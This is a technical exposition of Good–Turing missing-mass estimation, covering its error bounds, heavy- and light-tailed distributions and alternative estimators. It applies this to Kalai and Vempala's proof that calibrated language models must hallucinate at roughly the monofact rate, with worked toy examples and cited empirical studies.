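The square root of 0.608/n is 0.78/√n, which is much smaller than the two-sided margin of 5.1/√n at 95% confidence. Part of the difference comes from the proof, which adds the worst errors in GT and M as if they always occurred together. Chebyshev's inequality is a cruder method, but it gives a smaller 95% margin of 3.5/√n for large samples. It limits the probability of an error larger than ε to the mean squared error divided by ε². Once δ falls below about 2%, the exponential bound gives the smaller margin, and at one in a million its margin is 9.4/√n,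 compared with 780/√n from Chebyshev. The hallucination proof can therefore use very high confidence and still keep the margin small only because the bounds are exponential.

The variance of the missing mass cannot exceed about 0.26/n. *On Missing Mass Variance* (Skorski, 2021) gives a higher maximum, about 0.477/n, and suggests using it to judge how much concentration bounds could improve. Each item contributes p(x)²q(x)(1 − q(x)) to the variance, which is at most 0.26p(x)/n by the calculation behind Berend and Kontorovich's constant of 1.92, and the negative association between absences can only lower the total. The higher figure comes from replacing 1 − q(x) with np(x), which is a good approximation when np(x) is small, but np(x) is about 2.26 in the paper's worst case.

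A guarantee can also be tighter if it uses information about the distribution. Ben-Hamou and colleagues proved that the probability of M falling more than √(2vs) below its mean is at most e^(−s), where v is twice the expected number of items seen exactly twice, divided by n². (The expectation is for a sample whose size varies randomly around n, which makes little difference.) In the pond, 100 casts should catch only two or three species exactly twice. With a failure probability of 2.5%, their bound limits the shortfall to 5.8 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for the bound that holds for all distributions.

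### Other estimators

The natural benchmark is the minimax risk, the smallest worst-case mean squared error that any estimator can achieve. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that this risk is at least 1/(4n), to leading order, by reducing the problem to one about a biased coin.

If a source produces one common item with an unknown probability of at least one half and spreads the remaining probability evenly over e^n other items, a sample of n draws can cover only a negligible part of those other items. The missing mass is then almost exactly the probability of not getting the common item. Estimating it means estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses, and statisticians already knew that no method can guarantee a mean squared error below about 1/(4n) for that task.

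Good–Turing does as well as possible on these sources. Nearly every draw other than the common item is a singleton, so the GT estimate is close to the share of draws that are not the common item. Its worst-case squared error of 0.608/n comes from sources of a different shape. The square root of that error is 0.78/√n, compared with 0.5/√n for the lower limit, so another estimator could reduce the worst-case typical error by at most 36%. The lower limit does not show that any estimator achieves this reduction.

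Much larger improvements are possible for someone who knows more about the source. If it has m possible items, all equally likely, the missing mass is exactly 1 − d/m, where d is the number of distinct items seen. This formula is exact even for the evenly spread source on which Good–Turing does worst, but it can be badly wrong for other sources.

Han and colleagues judge their maximum-likelihood method by its estimates for all items, not by the missing mass alone. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σp(x) ln(p(x)/p̂(x)), where p(x) is the true probability of item x and p̂(x) is the estimate. This heavily penalises very low estimates for items that are fairly likely. They compare each method with an ideal estimator that is given the full list of true probabilities but not which item each one belongs to. A method's regret is its largest shortfall from this ideal.

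Ignoring logarithmic factors, the new method's regret shrinks as n^(−2/3), the fastest rate possible. A popular variant of Good–Turing, which uses observed frequencies for common items, can do no better than about n^(−1/2) when there are many possible items. For a million draws, these rates give 0.0001 and 0.001, respectively. But the upper bound for the new method also includes a logarithm raised to the fourteenth power, which is large enough that the theory does not settle which method is better for samples of realistic size.

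Han and colleagues learned the mixture of common and rare words from *Hamlet*, then used it to estimate word frequencies in Shakespeare's 38 other plays from a fifth of each text. Their method was more accurate than modified Good–Turing on 32 of the plays. On simulated data with a few very common items and many rare ones, modified Good–Turing was more accurate for small samples, but their method was more accurate for larger ones.

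None of this shows that the new method estimates the missing mass more accurately. In theory, it needs a safeguard for unseen items, because without one it can give them exponentially small probabilities. It also requires the number of possible items, whereas N_1/n does not.

### What a better estimator would change

The hallucination proof uses the true missing mass, M, until its last step. Kalai and Vempala first show that a calibrated generator must hallucinate at a rate close to M. Nobody can compute M from the training text, so they replace it with GT and subtract √(6 ln(6/δ)/n) to allow for the estimate being too high. A better estimator would replace GT in this step and need a smaller subtraction. The rate at which the generator must hallucinate would stay the same, because it depends on M and not on the estimator.

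In the birthday example, the subtraction at 99% confidence is 6.2 percentage points, so an estimate of 20% guarantees only that the missing mass is at least 13.8%. Someone who knew the missing mass exactly could use the true figure, which might be slightly above or below 20%, with no subtraction. A perfect estimator would eliminate at most 0.6 points of subtraction with a million statements and 0.02 points with a billion. It would not change the bound's other deductions, for miscalibration and lucky guesses.

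## How the tail of the distribution decides whether the estimate works

With a million draws, the two-sided margin at 95% confidence is about half a percentage point. That hardly matters if the missing mass is 20%, but if it is 0.1%, the margin is five times the missing mass. The guarantees so far limit only the additive error, to a few multiples of 1/√n. Once M is near or below 1/√n, they put almost no limit on the relative error, the difference between GT and M, divided by M.

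Most analyses of the estimator use additive error, according to the literature review in *Just Wing It* (2024). Ben-Hamou and colleagues point out that this can be too easy a test. The missing mass of any fixed distribution shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so the additive error of always guessing zero does too. *Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails* (Ohannessian and Dahleh, 2012) uses a stricter test, under which an estimator is consistent in relative error if the ratio GT/M approaches one as the sample grows.

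### The number of singletons sets the relative error

The formula for the mean squared error of GT becomes simpler, and exact, if the sample size varies randomly around n. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the error is then

(E[N_1] + 2E[N_2]) ÷ n²,

where N_1 and N_2 again count the items seen once and twice. The average missing mass is E[N_1]/n. Taking the square root of the first quantity and dividing by the second gives a typical relative error of

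√(E[N_1] + 2E[N_2]) ÷ E[N_1].

The sample size cancels out of the relative error. If items seen twice are no more common than singletons, the relative error is between 1 and 1.73 times 1/√E[N_1]. It is between 1% and 2% with 10,000 singletons, and around 100% with two, whether those two come from a thousand draws or a billion.

GT/M therefore approaches one if the expected number of singletons grows without limit. Ben-Hamou and colleagues proved this under an extra condition on the items seen twice, which Mossel and Ohannessian say is unnecessary. An item with probability much greater than 1/n will usually turn up many times, so the singletons have to come from items with probabilities of about 1/n or less, and the tail of the distribution determines how many such items there are.

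### A distribution that never has enough singletons

The number of tosses a fair coin takes to land heads follows a geometric distribution, p(x) = 2^(−x). In 1,000 repetitions, the result should be 1 about 500 times, 2 about 250 times, and 10 about once. Results well below 10 are common and results well above it are almost always missing, so only a few results near 10 have much chance of being singletons.

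Doubling the number of rounds moves this zone from 10 to 11 but doesn't widen it. The expected number of singletons is

Σ n2^(−x)(1 − 2^(−x))^(n−1) ≈ 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44

for every large n, apart from a ripple in the fifth decimal place. A formula from Louchard, Prodinger and Ward (2005), in *The number of distinct values of some multiplicity in sequences*, also gives the spread around that average. About 19% of large samples have no singletons, 37% have one, 29% have two and 15% have more.

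The next table shows three possible outcomes of 1,000 rounds. In each, every result from 1 to 9 came up at least twice.

| Results from 10 upwards | M | GT | GT/M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at least twice, nothing higher | 0.00098 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 once, nothing higher | 0.00098 | 0.001 | 1.02 |
| 10 and 11 once each, nothing higher | 0.00049 | 0.002 | 4.1 |

Each of these three results has a probability of between 3% and 8%, so none is a fluke. After a million rounds the same patterns are about as likely, with 20 and 21 in place of 10 and 11, so GT/M never converges. The typical error is about 1.7/n, larger than the average missing mass of 1.44/n. This error is still very small in additive terms, at about two in a million after a million rounds.

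Ohannessian and Dahleh were the first to prove that GT fails in this way. Their proof covers geometric distributions in which each probability is less than about 0.24 times the one before. The ratio in the coin example is 0.5, so their proof doesn't cover it, but the formula from Louchard and colleagues does.

### Power laws

Under a power law, probabilities shrink much more slowly. If p(x) is proportional to x^(−1/α), for some α between 0 and 1, the number of items with probability at least t is proportional to t^(−α). The closer the tail index α is to 1, the heavier the tail. Ohannessian and Dahleh proved that GT is consistent in relative error for all these distributions, and for others that differ from a power law only by a slowly changing factor such as a logarithm.

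Let D(n) be the expected number of distinct items in n draws. For a power law, D(n) is close to cn^α for some constant c. The next draw adds a new distinct item with a probability equal to the missing mass, so

E[M_n] = D(n+1) − D(n) ≈ αcn^(α−1).

The expected number of singletons is about n times this, or αcn^α, which is α times D(n). As the sample grows, singletons therefore stay a constant fraction α of the distinct items, while GT, their fraction of the draws, falls in proportion to n^(α−1).

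These laws hold in the limit, but the missing mass also has an upper bound of the same form at every sample size. Decrouez, Grabchak and Paris (2016) proved such a bound, with explicit constants, in *Finite sample properties of the mean occupancy counts and probabilities*. For α = 1/2 the bound is about six times the limiting value, so it is a better guide to how fast the missing mass declines than to its size.

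The number of singletons grows without limit, so the relative error shrinks at a rate of n^(−α/2). Ayed, Battiston and colleagues proved in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) that no estimator can achieve a faster rate for every power law with a given α. GT achieves this rate without requiring α as an input. The rate can still be slow. If α = 1/4, halving the relative error takes 256 times as many draws.

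### Between the geometric and the power law

Some distributions have lighter tails than any power law but still produce more and more singletons as the sample grows. Ben-Hamou and colleagues give the example of probabilities that shrink like q^√x, where q is a constant below 1. For q = 1/2, the expected number of singletons is about 26 after a thousand draws, 54 after a million and 83 after a billion. The Good–Turing estimate is consistent here, but its typical relative error after a million draws is 19%. Halving that error would take more than 10^17 times as many draws.

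The next table compares five distributions after a million draws.

| p(x) proportional to | Expected singletons | Average GT | Typical relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−x) | 1.4 | 0.00014% | 118% |
| x^(−4), α = 1/4 | 9.5 | 0.00095% | 43% |
| 2^(−√x) | 54 | 0.0054% | 19% |
| x^(−2), α = 1/2 | 691 | 0.069% | 4.7% |
| x^(−4/3), α = 3/4 | 33,000 | 3.3% | 0.6% |

The power law with α = 1/4 eventually has a heavier tail than 2^(−√x), but it produces fewer singletons until about ten billion draws. Consistency describes only the limit, so for a sample of a given size, the number of singletons is a better guide to whether the estimate works than the type of distribution. Real lists of people or restaurants are also finite, so they can resemble a power law only down to some smallest probability. Once n is far beyond the inverse of that probability, the singletons run out.

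### No estimator works for every distribution

Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator is consistent in relative error for every distribution. A better method than GT might avoid the failure on the coin example, but it would then fail on some other distribution.

Their construction starts from p(x) = 2^(−x). Item 1 keeps its probability of 1/2, and every later item splits into two, one with a quarter of the original probability and the other with three quarters. Either member of each pair can get the larger share, so there are infinitely many versions of the distribution. Items 2 and 3 together have probability 1/4, items 4 and 5 have 1/8, items 6 and 7 have 1/16, and all later items have the remaining 1/16.

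Consider two versions that agree on items 1 to 5. In version A, item 6 has a probability of 1/64 and item 7 has 3/64. In version B these are the other way round. Suppose 52 draws contain every item from 1 to 6 and nothing else. The missing mass is then

- 3/64 + 4/64 = 7/64 in version A,
- 1/64 + 4/64 = 5/64 in version B.

The two differ by a factor of 7/5, but an estimator depends only on the sample, so it must give the same answer for both. The best compromise is about 5.83/64, which has a relative error of one sixth in either case.

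To complete the proof, Mossel and Ohannessian had to show that such a sample is likely enough under both versions. They used a coupling, a way of generating two samples together so that each follows its own distribution but they match as often as possible. Each step produces one draw for A and one for B:

- With probability 56/64, both draws are the same item from 1 to 5.
- With probability 1/64, both are item 6.
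- With probability 1/64, both are item 7.
- With probability 2/64, the draw for A is item 7 and the draw for B is item 6.
- With probability 4/64, both are later items, chosen independently.

In the draws for A alone, item 6 has probability 1/64 and item 7 has probability 3/64, as version A requires. The draws for B likewise match version B. There is about a 0.1% probability that all 52 steps fall under the first two cases and cover items 1 to 6, in which case the two samples are identical.

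The same argument works for every later pair, with the sample size doubling each time. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that the probability of identical samples never falls below 0.02%. When the samples are identical, the estimate is wrong by at least a sixth for A or for B, so for at least one of them, an error that large has a probability of at least 0.01%.

To build a single distribution on which a given estimator keeps failing, we go through the pairs in order and choose for each one the split that makes the estimator fail at the corresponding sample size. At least one of the two splits does so, however the later pairs are split, because the sample that causes the failure contains no later items and their total probability doesn't depend on the splits. The estimator therefore fails on the resulting distribution at 13, 26, 52, 104 draws and so on without end.

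Consistency requires the probability of an error of a sixth to shrink to zero. Here it never does, so even a chance of one in 10,000 is enough to rule out consistency. Mossel and Ohannessian didn't try to find the largest probability that their method could give.

Ayed and colleagues found a simpler proof by drawing the distribution itself at random from a Dirichlet process, a standard Bayesian prior for unknown distributions. Given a large sample of size n, the missing mass then has a mean of about θ/n and a standard deviation of about √θ/n, where θ is a parameter of the prior. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is about 1/√θ, which does not depend on n. So even someone who knew the prior exactly could not reduce the relative error of their estimate by collecting more data.

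The theorem rules out a method that works for all distributions, but knowing the type of distribution can still help. If we know that a source is an unaltered geometric distribution, we can estimate its one unknown ratio from the average of the recorded numbers, then use the formula to calculate the probabilities of the unseen numbers. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that this method is consistent in relative error. It requires the items to be numbers in a meaningful order, with a known formula for their probabilities, and nobody has such a formula for how often a text will mention each person's birthday.

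### What more data does to the estimate

The constant fraction in Kalai and Vempala's remark about power laws is therefore α, and the monofact rate falls as n^(α−1) while that fraction holds steady. With p(x) proportional to x^(−2), so that α = 1/2, the expected numbers are:

| Draws | Distinct items | Singletons | Singletons ÷ distinct items | GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 138 | 69 | 0.50 | 0.69% |
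| 40,000 | 276 | 138 | 0.50 | 0.35% |

With α = 1/2, quadrupling the data halves GT. With α = 3/4 it would lower GT by only 29%, and with α = 1/4 by 65%. When α = 1, which Ben-Hamou and colleagues treat separately, almost all distinct items are singletons, and GT still tends to zero but more slowly than any power of n.

Dividing the number of singletons in the sample by the number of distinct items gives an estimate of α. In the text with 10,000 statements about 4,000 people, 800 people appear once, so the estimated α is 0.2 and GT is 8%. If the source follows a power law, GT should fall to about 2.6% with 40,000 statements. Ben-Hamou and colleagues provide a way to check that assumption with a second estimate of α, which is twice the number of people mentioned exactly twice, divided by the number mentioned at least twice. If the two estimates differ greatly in a large sample, a power law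 probably describes the source poorly.

All these rates assume that the extra data comes from the same source. Adding a new kind of document changes the distribution, which can raise GT.

### When the hallucination bound becomes uninformative

At 99% confidence, Kalai and Vempala's bound subtracts 7/√n from GT to allow for sampling error. For the power law with α = 1/2 in the table, GT is about 0.69/√n, so the subtraction is about ten times as large as GT at every sample size and the bound is always negative. With α = 3/4, GT falls only as n^(−1/4) and exceeds the subtraction from about 2,000 draws onwards. With α below 1/2, GT falls faster than the subtraction, so the subtraction becomes larger relative to GT as the sample grows.

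A negative lower bound on a hallucination rate is true but useless, since no rate can be below zero. Part of the problem is that the subtraction has to be large enough for every possible distribution. Ben-Hamou and colleagues derived a margin from the observed counts instead. For samples whose size varies randomly around n,

M ≥ GT − (√(2(N_1 + 2N_2) ln(1/δ)) + 4 ln(1/δ)) ÷ n,

and this holds together with a matching upper limit with probability at least 1 − 4δ. For a million draws with α = 1/2, the expected counts give a lower limit of 0.056% at 99% confidence, compared with a GT of 0.069%. The all-purpose margin for the same sample is 0.7%. This limit could replace GT − 7/√n in the hallucination bound where its sampling assumptions hold.

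The improved limit rises above zero at this confidence level only when there are roughly 50 to 60 singletons. The coin example never has that many, and its missing mass could be anything from a small fraction of 1/n to several times 1/n. The theorem still holds for such a source, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether calibration forces one false statement in a hundred thousand or one in a million.

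The terms that the bound subtracts can also easily exceed a small missing mass. If the missing mass is 0.01%, a miscalibration of one percentage point makes the bound negative, even if the missing mass is known exactly. The model may still hallucinate often about facts of that kind, but for reasons other than the missing mass.

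## The Kalai–Vempala model of facts, falsehoods and calibration

Good–Turing estimation deals only with true statements. To apply it to hallucination, Kalai and Vempala needed exact definitions of the source, falsehood and calibration. They presented the resulting model in 2024 at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. The model is deliberately simple and assumes ideal conditions for the language model, so any hallucination that remains has a purely statistical cause.

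### A random world

In this model, a world is a probability distribution over documents. In one world Alexa had a tuna sandwich last Tuesday and some documents report it. In another she had soup. The model has three steps:

1. Chance picks a world from a large collection of possible ones.
2. That world produces n documents, each drawn independently. These are the training text.
3. A training algorithm turns the n documents into a language model, which is another distribution over documents.

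The first step chooses a world at random, even though we live in only one. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that many different worlds could have produced the same training text, so the text alone does not determine how much a model hallucinates. Also, for any single world, an algorithm could avoid hallucinating entirely by ignoring the training text and outputting that world's true distribution, already written into its code. Such an algorithm would fail in nearly all the other worlds, so choosing the world at random rules it out.

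Each document contains at most one factoid, though many documents can express the same factoid in different words. The true probability of a factoid y, written p(y), is the sum of the probabilities of all the documents that express it. Similarly, g(y) is the probability that the language model, or generator, g outputs a document that expresses y. A document without a factoid is treated as containing a special empty factoid, which is always a fact.

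Two divisions of the factoids matter:

- O contains the observed factoids, those in the training text, and U contains all the others.
- F contains the facts, those with p(y) above zero, and H contains all the others, the hallucinations.

The training text has no errors, so every factoid in O is also in F, and every factoid in H is also in U. The unseen factoids are therefore the hallucinations and the facts missing from the text. The missing mass, p(U), lies entirely on the missing facts. The generator's probability for unseen factoids, g(U), can be spread over both groups, and the part on hallucinations is the hallucination rate, g(H).

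Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built a small working version of the Kalai–Vempala model from a film database. Each document is one line that names an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They trained a model on 10,000 of these lines and had it generate 10,000 more. A line that credits *Dune: Part Two* to Christopher Nolan instead of Denis Villeneuve is a hallucination.

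The Kalai–Vempala model has no prompts, so the generator writes each document from scratch. Kalai and Vempala note that beginning every document with the same text, such as "Document:", would make no difference. Varied prompts could raise the hallucination rate, for example if users asked for the names of the fifteen elves of San Salami, who don't exist. They could also lower it if they already contained all the facts the answers need.

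In this model, a fact is any statement the source could produce, which is not quite the same as a true statement. If the source would never include a particular person's birthday, all 365 dates count as hallucinations, including the correct one. Kalai and Vempala say that the set of facts could instead be defined separately, based on the world, but that this would require more notation.

### Calibration as averaging

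Suppose there are only four factoids, with true probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares them with three generators.

| Factoid | True probability | Averaged generator | Overconfident generator | Nudged generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.301 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.299 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.201 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.199 |

The averaged generator groups A with B and C with D, then gives each factoid the average true probability of its group. Kalai and Vempala call this operation coarsening. If a group G has |G| factoids and total true probability p(G), each member gets p(G)/|G|. A generator is calibrated if coarsening the true probabilities with some grouping produces exactly the generator's probabilities.

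The averaged generator is therefore calibrated. The factoids it assigns probability 0.3 have a true average probability of 0.3, and those it assigns 0.2 have a true average of 0.2. Other groupings also give calibrated generators. If every factoid is in its own group, the generator matches the true distribution exactly, and if all four are in one group, each gets 0.25.

All four factoids in the table are facts, but a group can also contain falsehoods. If a fact with a probability of 0.3 shares a group with two falsehoods, the generator gives each of the three a probability of 0.1, so 0.2 moves from the fact to the falsehoods. The generator is still calibrated, even though it now sometimes hallucinates.

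To measure miscalibration, we group the factoids to which the generator gives equal probabilities, average the true probabilities within each group, and compare the result with the generator:

Mis = ½ Σ |averaged true probability of y − g(y)|,

where the sum runs over all factoids. This is the total variation distance, and it equals the largest disagreement between the two distributions about the probability of any set of factoids. The overconfident generator differs from the averages by 0.1 on each factoid, so its miscalibration is 0.2. It gives A and B a combined probability of 80%, and the truth is 60%.

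Miscalibration and distance from the truth are different quantities. The averaged generator has zero miscalibration, even though it is also 0.2 away from the true probabilities by the same measure.

### Why the definition needs bins

The nudged generator is almost identical to the averaged one, but no two of its probabilities are equal, so every factoid forms its own group and the averaging has no effect. Its miscalibration is 0.198. A real model would rarely give two statements exactly the same probability, so to be calibrated under this definition it would have to match the true distribution almost perfectly.

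Grouping factoids with similar probabilities solves this problem. In their main definition, Kalai and Vempala sort the factoids by g(y) and split them into b bins, each with roughly the same share of the generator's output. They also allow bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale. Miao and Kearns use logarithmic bins, with each bin's lower edge 10% below its upper edge. For the nudged generator, these bins group A with B and C with D, and miscalibration falls to 0.002.

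What calibration requires depends on how fine the bins are, as Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. With very fine bins, a calibrated generator must be close to the true distribution everywhere. With a single bin, only a generator that gives every factoid the same probability has zero miscalibration, and even a perfect copy of the four true probabilities would have a miscalibration of 0.2. The hallucination bound holds for any number of bins. With 10% bins, Miao and Kearns needed about 200 of them, and they got nearly the same results from bins that each held an equal share of the output.

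A simpler measure of miscalibration compares only the totals for each bin, so it ignores errors within a bin. Kalai and Vempala prove that with logarithmic bins of relative width ε, this measure is at most ε smaller than the full one. It can therefore replace Mis in the bound if we subtract a further ε, which is ten percentage points with 10% bins.

### Facts instead of tokens

Calibration on tokens has little bearing on hallucination, though it is easier to check because a language model directly outputs a probability for each token. Kalai and Vempala give the example of trigram models, older language models that predict each word from the previous two. These are naturally calibrated on tokens, yet hallucination was never much of a problem with them because they mostly produce gibberish.

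The same fact can also be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or with a full sentence, and its confidence in the fact is the total probability of all such answers. Nakkiran and colleagues show that for training to correct a model's overconfidence in Paris, it has to adjust the probabilities of all these wordings together, beginning with the first token. The model therefore needs some internal estimate of which answer it will give before it writes anything.

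Base models usually had such an estimate when they answered directly, but not when they reasoned step by step through maths problems, and in that case their answers were no longer calibrated. When the researchers sampled many solutions to the same school-level problem, the most frequent answer was nearly always right, but it appeared in well under 100% of the solutions. So training on tokens can produce calibration on meanings but does not guarantee it.

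Calibration defined on facts may be computationally infeasible to measure. The calculation requires adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each factoid. It also requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows for real text. Kalai and Vempala suggest testing the theory on artificial data in which each fact has one standard form. The film lines meet this requirement, and Miao and Kearns could calculate the miscalibration exactly because they constructed the distribution themselves.

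### Far more falsehoods than facts

Calibration forces a generator to assert unseen factoids, but some of those are true. Two further assumptions limit how often it can hit on them. The first, sparsity, is that falsehoods far outnumber facts:

|F| ≤ e^(−s) |H|.

The bars mean the number of factoids in a set, and a larger s corresponds to more falsehoods for each fact. If the source gives each person's birthday, there are 364 false dates for each true one, so s = ln 364, or about 5.9. If a lunch can be any of 200 foods at any of 500 restaurants, there are 99,999 false reports for each true one, and s is about 11.5.

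The ratio depends partly on how we define the factoids. A reference that omits an author's middle name is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and counting every such variant as a separate falsehood would inflate s. Kalai and Vempala suggest leaving these minor variants out of the list.

### No clues about the unseen

Sparsity would not matter to a generator that could tell which unseen factoids were true. The second assumption, regularity, is that the training text gives no clue. It has two parts:

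- Regular facts: given the training text, every unseen factoid has the same probability of being a fact.
- Regular probabilities: given the training text, p(y) has the same expected value for every unseen factoid y.

The first part concerns whether an unseen factoid is true, and the second concerns how often the source would state it.

Kalai and Vempala describe a world that satisfies both, built by picking N facts at random from all the factoids, shuffling them, and giving the fact in position i a probability proportional to i^(−k). With k = 0 all facts are equally common, and a larger k concentrates the probability on a few of them.

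Suppose there are a million factoids, 1,000 of them facts, and the training text contains 600 of those facts. The other 400 are among the 999,400 unseen factoids, so each unseen factoid has a 0.04% chance of being a fact. If the expected missing mass is 10%, each has an expected probability of about one in ten million. Even someone who knows N and k exactly cannot improve on these estimates, because the shuffle removes any connection between a factoid's content and its truth.

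Real facts constrain one another more than this. In a second world, each person eats one random food at one random place on each date, and the source is equally likely to report any of these lunches. Once the training text reports Alexa's lunch on Tuesday, every other lunch for Alexa on that day is false. The world is no longer regular, because those factoids remain in U with a probability of zero, while the lunches of people whose Tuesday lunch is still unknown have a higher probability than average.

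To cover such cases, Kalai and Vempala allow the likeliest unseen factoid to exceed the average by a factor of up to r. For facts the condition is

P(y is a fact, given the training text) ≤ r × (expected number of unseen facts) ÷ |U|,

and for probabilities it is the same with p(y) and p(U) in place of the chance and the number. A regular world has r = 1.

If the text reports half of all lunches, about half the unseen factoids are certainly false and r is about 2. If it reports every lunch but one, all the remaining probability falls on that lunch and r is roughly the total number of lunches. The definition has to cover every possible training text, so the only general limit on r in this world is the number of people times the number of dates, which would make the bound useless for a large population. Kalai and Vempala mention that the condition could apply only to likely training texts,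 which would exclude such extreme cases.

Habits cause a more serious problem. If Alexa eats the same sandwich at the same place every day, anyone who has read a few reports can guess the next one. That report's chance of being true is close to one, while the average is about one in 200,000. Kalai and Vempala accept that r becomes prohibitively large if some people eat predictably, and that a model which learns their habits might hallucinate less.

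Science offers many clues that make some untested ideas much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that, under sparsity and regularity, a generator would almost never state a true fact absent from its training text. They replace regularity with a frontier, a limited set of unseen statements that the training text makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each of these has between a 20% and a 50% chance of being true, a generator that draws on them will make, on average, between one discovery for every four falsehoods and one for every falsehood.

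Language models tested on materials science and gene regulation reproduced some results that appeared only after their training data ended. The regularity assumption therefore describes such fields poorly, and the bound is better suited to facts such as what someone ate for lunch.

### The bound

For a regular world with sparsity s, and any training algorithm whatever, Kalai and Vempala's Corollary 1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

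g(H) ≥ monofact rate − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The left-hand side is the share of the generator's documents that contain a hallucination. The bound holds because a calibrated generator must give unseen factoids nearly as much probability as the true distribution does, and almost all of those factoids are false. The probability 1 − δ is over the choice of both world and training text, so in a few worlds an algorithm may do better by chance.

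The monofact rate estimates the missing mass, and Mis measures how much the generator's miscalibration lowers the bound on its hallucination rate. With exact groups, a generator that only repeats its training text has a miscalibration at least as large as the missing mass, so the bound allows a hallucination rate of zero.

The third term allows for lucky guesses. At 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and the term becomes 300e^(−s), or 300 divided by the number of falsehoods per fact. Keeping it below one percentage point requires more than 30,000 falsehoods per fact. In a regular world, the term is 0.3 points with 99,999 false lunches for each true one, but 82 points with 364 false birthdays for each true one. At this confidence level, the corollary proves nothing about birthdays, even if the monofact rate is 20%.

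Most of that loss comes from requiring near-certainty. On average, the allowance needed is at most 2e^(−s), or about half a percentage point with 364 falsehoods per fact. The term is r times as large for worlds that are only roughly regular. If the facts are regular but their probabilities are not, a weaker version of the bound has a term that also grows with n.

The last term is the allowance for sampling error, about 6.2/√n at 99% confidence. Miao and Kearns call the last two terms negligible for realistic amounts of data. This is right for the sampling term, but more data doesn't shrink the allowance for lucky guesses. That allowance is tiny in their case because wrong combinations of actors, films, directors and years vastly outnumber right ones.

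Suppose a million documents have a monofact rate of 20%, the generator's miscalibration is 3 percentage points, and there are a million falsehoods for every fact. At 99% confidence, the allowances for lucky guesses and sampling are 0.03 and 0.62 points, so the hallucination rate is at least 16.35%. Most of the 3.65-point reduction from the monofact rate comes from miscalibration.

### Lunch posts and article references

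Different kinds of fact have very different monofact rates, so the bound differs between them. Kalai and Vempala contrast two kinds. The first is posts about who ate what, when, where and why. People rarely write about someone else's meals, so we might imagine that half of these posts report a meal no other post mentions. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the meals it reports.

This rate is a share of the lunch posts, not of everything the model writes. If 100,000 of a million documents are lunch posts and half of those are singletons, the monofact rate for lunches is 5% of all documents. The bound implies that about 5% of the model's output will be invented lunches.

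A further corollary covers k kinds of fact at once. Because the bound could fail for any one of them, the corollary multiplies the allowance for lucky guesses by k and replaces 6/δ with 6k/δ in the sampling term. For 100 kinds at 99% confidence, the sampling term rises only from 6.2/√n to 8.1/√n, but the allowance for lucky guesses becomes 100 times larger.

References to research articles are the second kind of fact, and their monofact rate should be low. Even an article that nobody cites tends to appear on the authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. The main exceptions are articles published in the last day or so. In *When calibration goes awry*, a summary of a conference talk, Kalai remarks that the low estimate is odd because models are notorious for hallucinating references.

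Some evidence supports the view that missing mass does not cause hallucinations. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five articles on each of 20 topics in computer science and checked all 100 references by hand. Only 15 were completely correct, 68 pointed to a real article but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known article. The median number of citations was 818, which means that many of these articles must have appeared repeatedly in the training text. References were nearly word-perfect only for articles with more than about 1,200 citations.

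The corollary does not apply to GPT-4.1, because it is a post-trained model that was answering prompts, and citation counts are only a rough guide to how often a reference occurs in training text. The model got titles and first authors right at much lower citation counts than it did journals, volumes and page numbers. One reason may be that many mentions of an article leave out the journal, volume and page numbers. A reference is then several factoids, and its title could be common in the training text while its page numbers are rare.

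Kalai and Vempala say their analysis justifies giving a model a database of facts to consult as it writes, even one built entirely from its training text. Such a database could correct an invented reference if the training text contains the right one, but it could not supply what someone ate for lunch if the text never mentioned it.

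## Proof that a calibrated generator hallucinates at about the missing-mass rate

Kalai and Vempala prove their bound for the true missing mass, p(U), and use Good–Turing estimation only in the last step. We can check each step numerically in an invented world simple enough to calculate exactly.

### A toy world and three generators

The toy world has a million factoids, and 100 of them, chosen at random, are facts. Every document states one fact, and all 100 facts are equally likely, so each has probability 0.01. The training text consists of 100 documents.

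The probability that a particular fact is absent from all 100 documents is 0.99^100, or about 0.366, so this is also the expected missing mass. Suppose the text misses 37 facts. Then O contains the 63 observed facts, and U contains the other 999,937 factoids, of which 37 are facts and 999,900 are false. The missing mass is 37 × 0.01 = 0.37.

Three generators could come out of training on this text:

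- The balanced generator spreads 63% of its output evenly over the observed facts and 37% evenly over the unseen factoids.
- The repeater spreads all its output evenly over the observed facts.
- The uniform generator gives every factoid a probability of one in a million.

The balanced generator is calibrated because it gives each observed fact its true probability of 0.01 and each unseen factoid the average true probability of the unseen factoids, about 0.37 in a million. Only 37 of those 999,937 unseen factoids are true, so nearly all the ones it generates are false, and its hallucination rate is 0.36999.

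The repeater never hallucinates, but it is miscalibrated. The observed facts make up 63% of real documents and 100% of the repeater's output, so its miscalibration is 0.37. A generator that also copied the text's repetitions, assigning probability 0.03 to a fact stated three times, would have the same miscalibration.

The uniform generator is calibrated, since the average true probability of all the factoids is one in a million, but it hallucinates 99.99% of the time. So although calibration sets a minimum hallucination rate of about 0.37 in this world, a calibrated generator can hallucinate much more often.

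### Fixing the training text first

The Kalai–Vempala model starts with a world, which then produces the training text. The proof instead fixes a training text and weights each possible world by its probability given that text. This is valid because both orders give every pair of world and text the same probability.

In the toy world, the text reveals 63 facts. The other 37 could be any 37 of the 999,937 unseen factoids, and every choice is equally likely. There are more than 10^178 choices.

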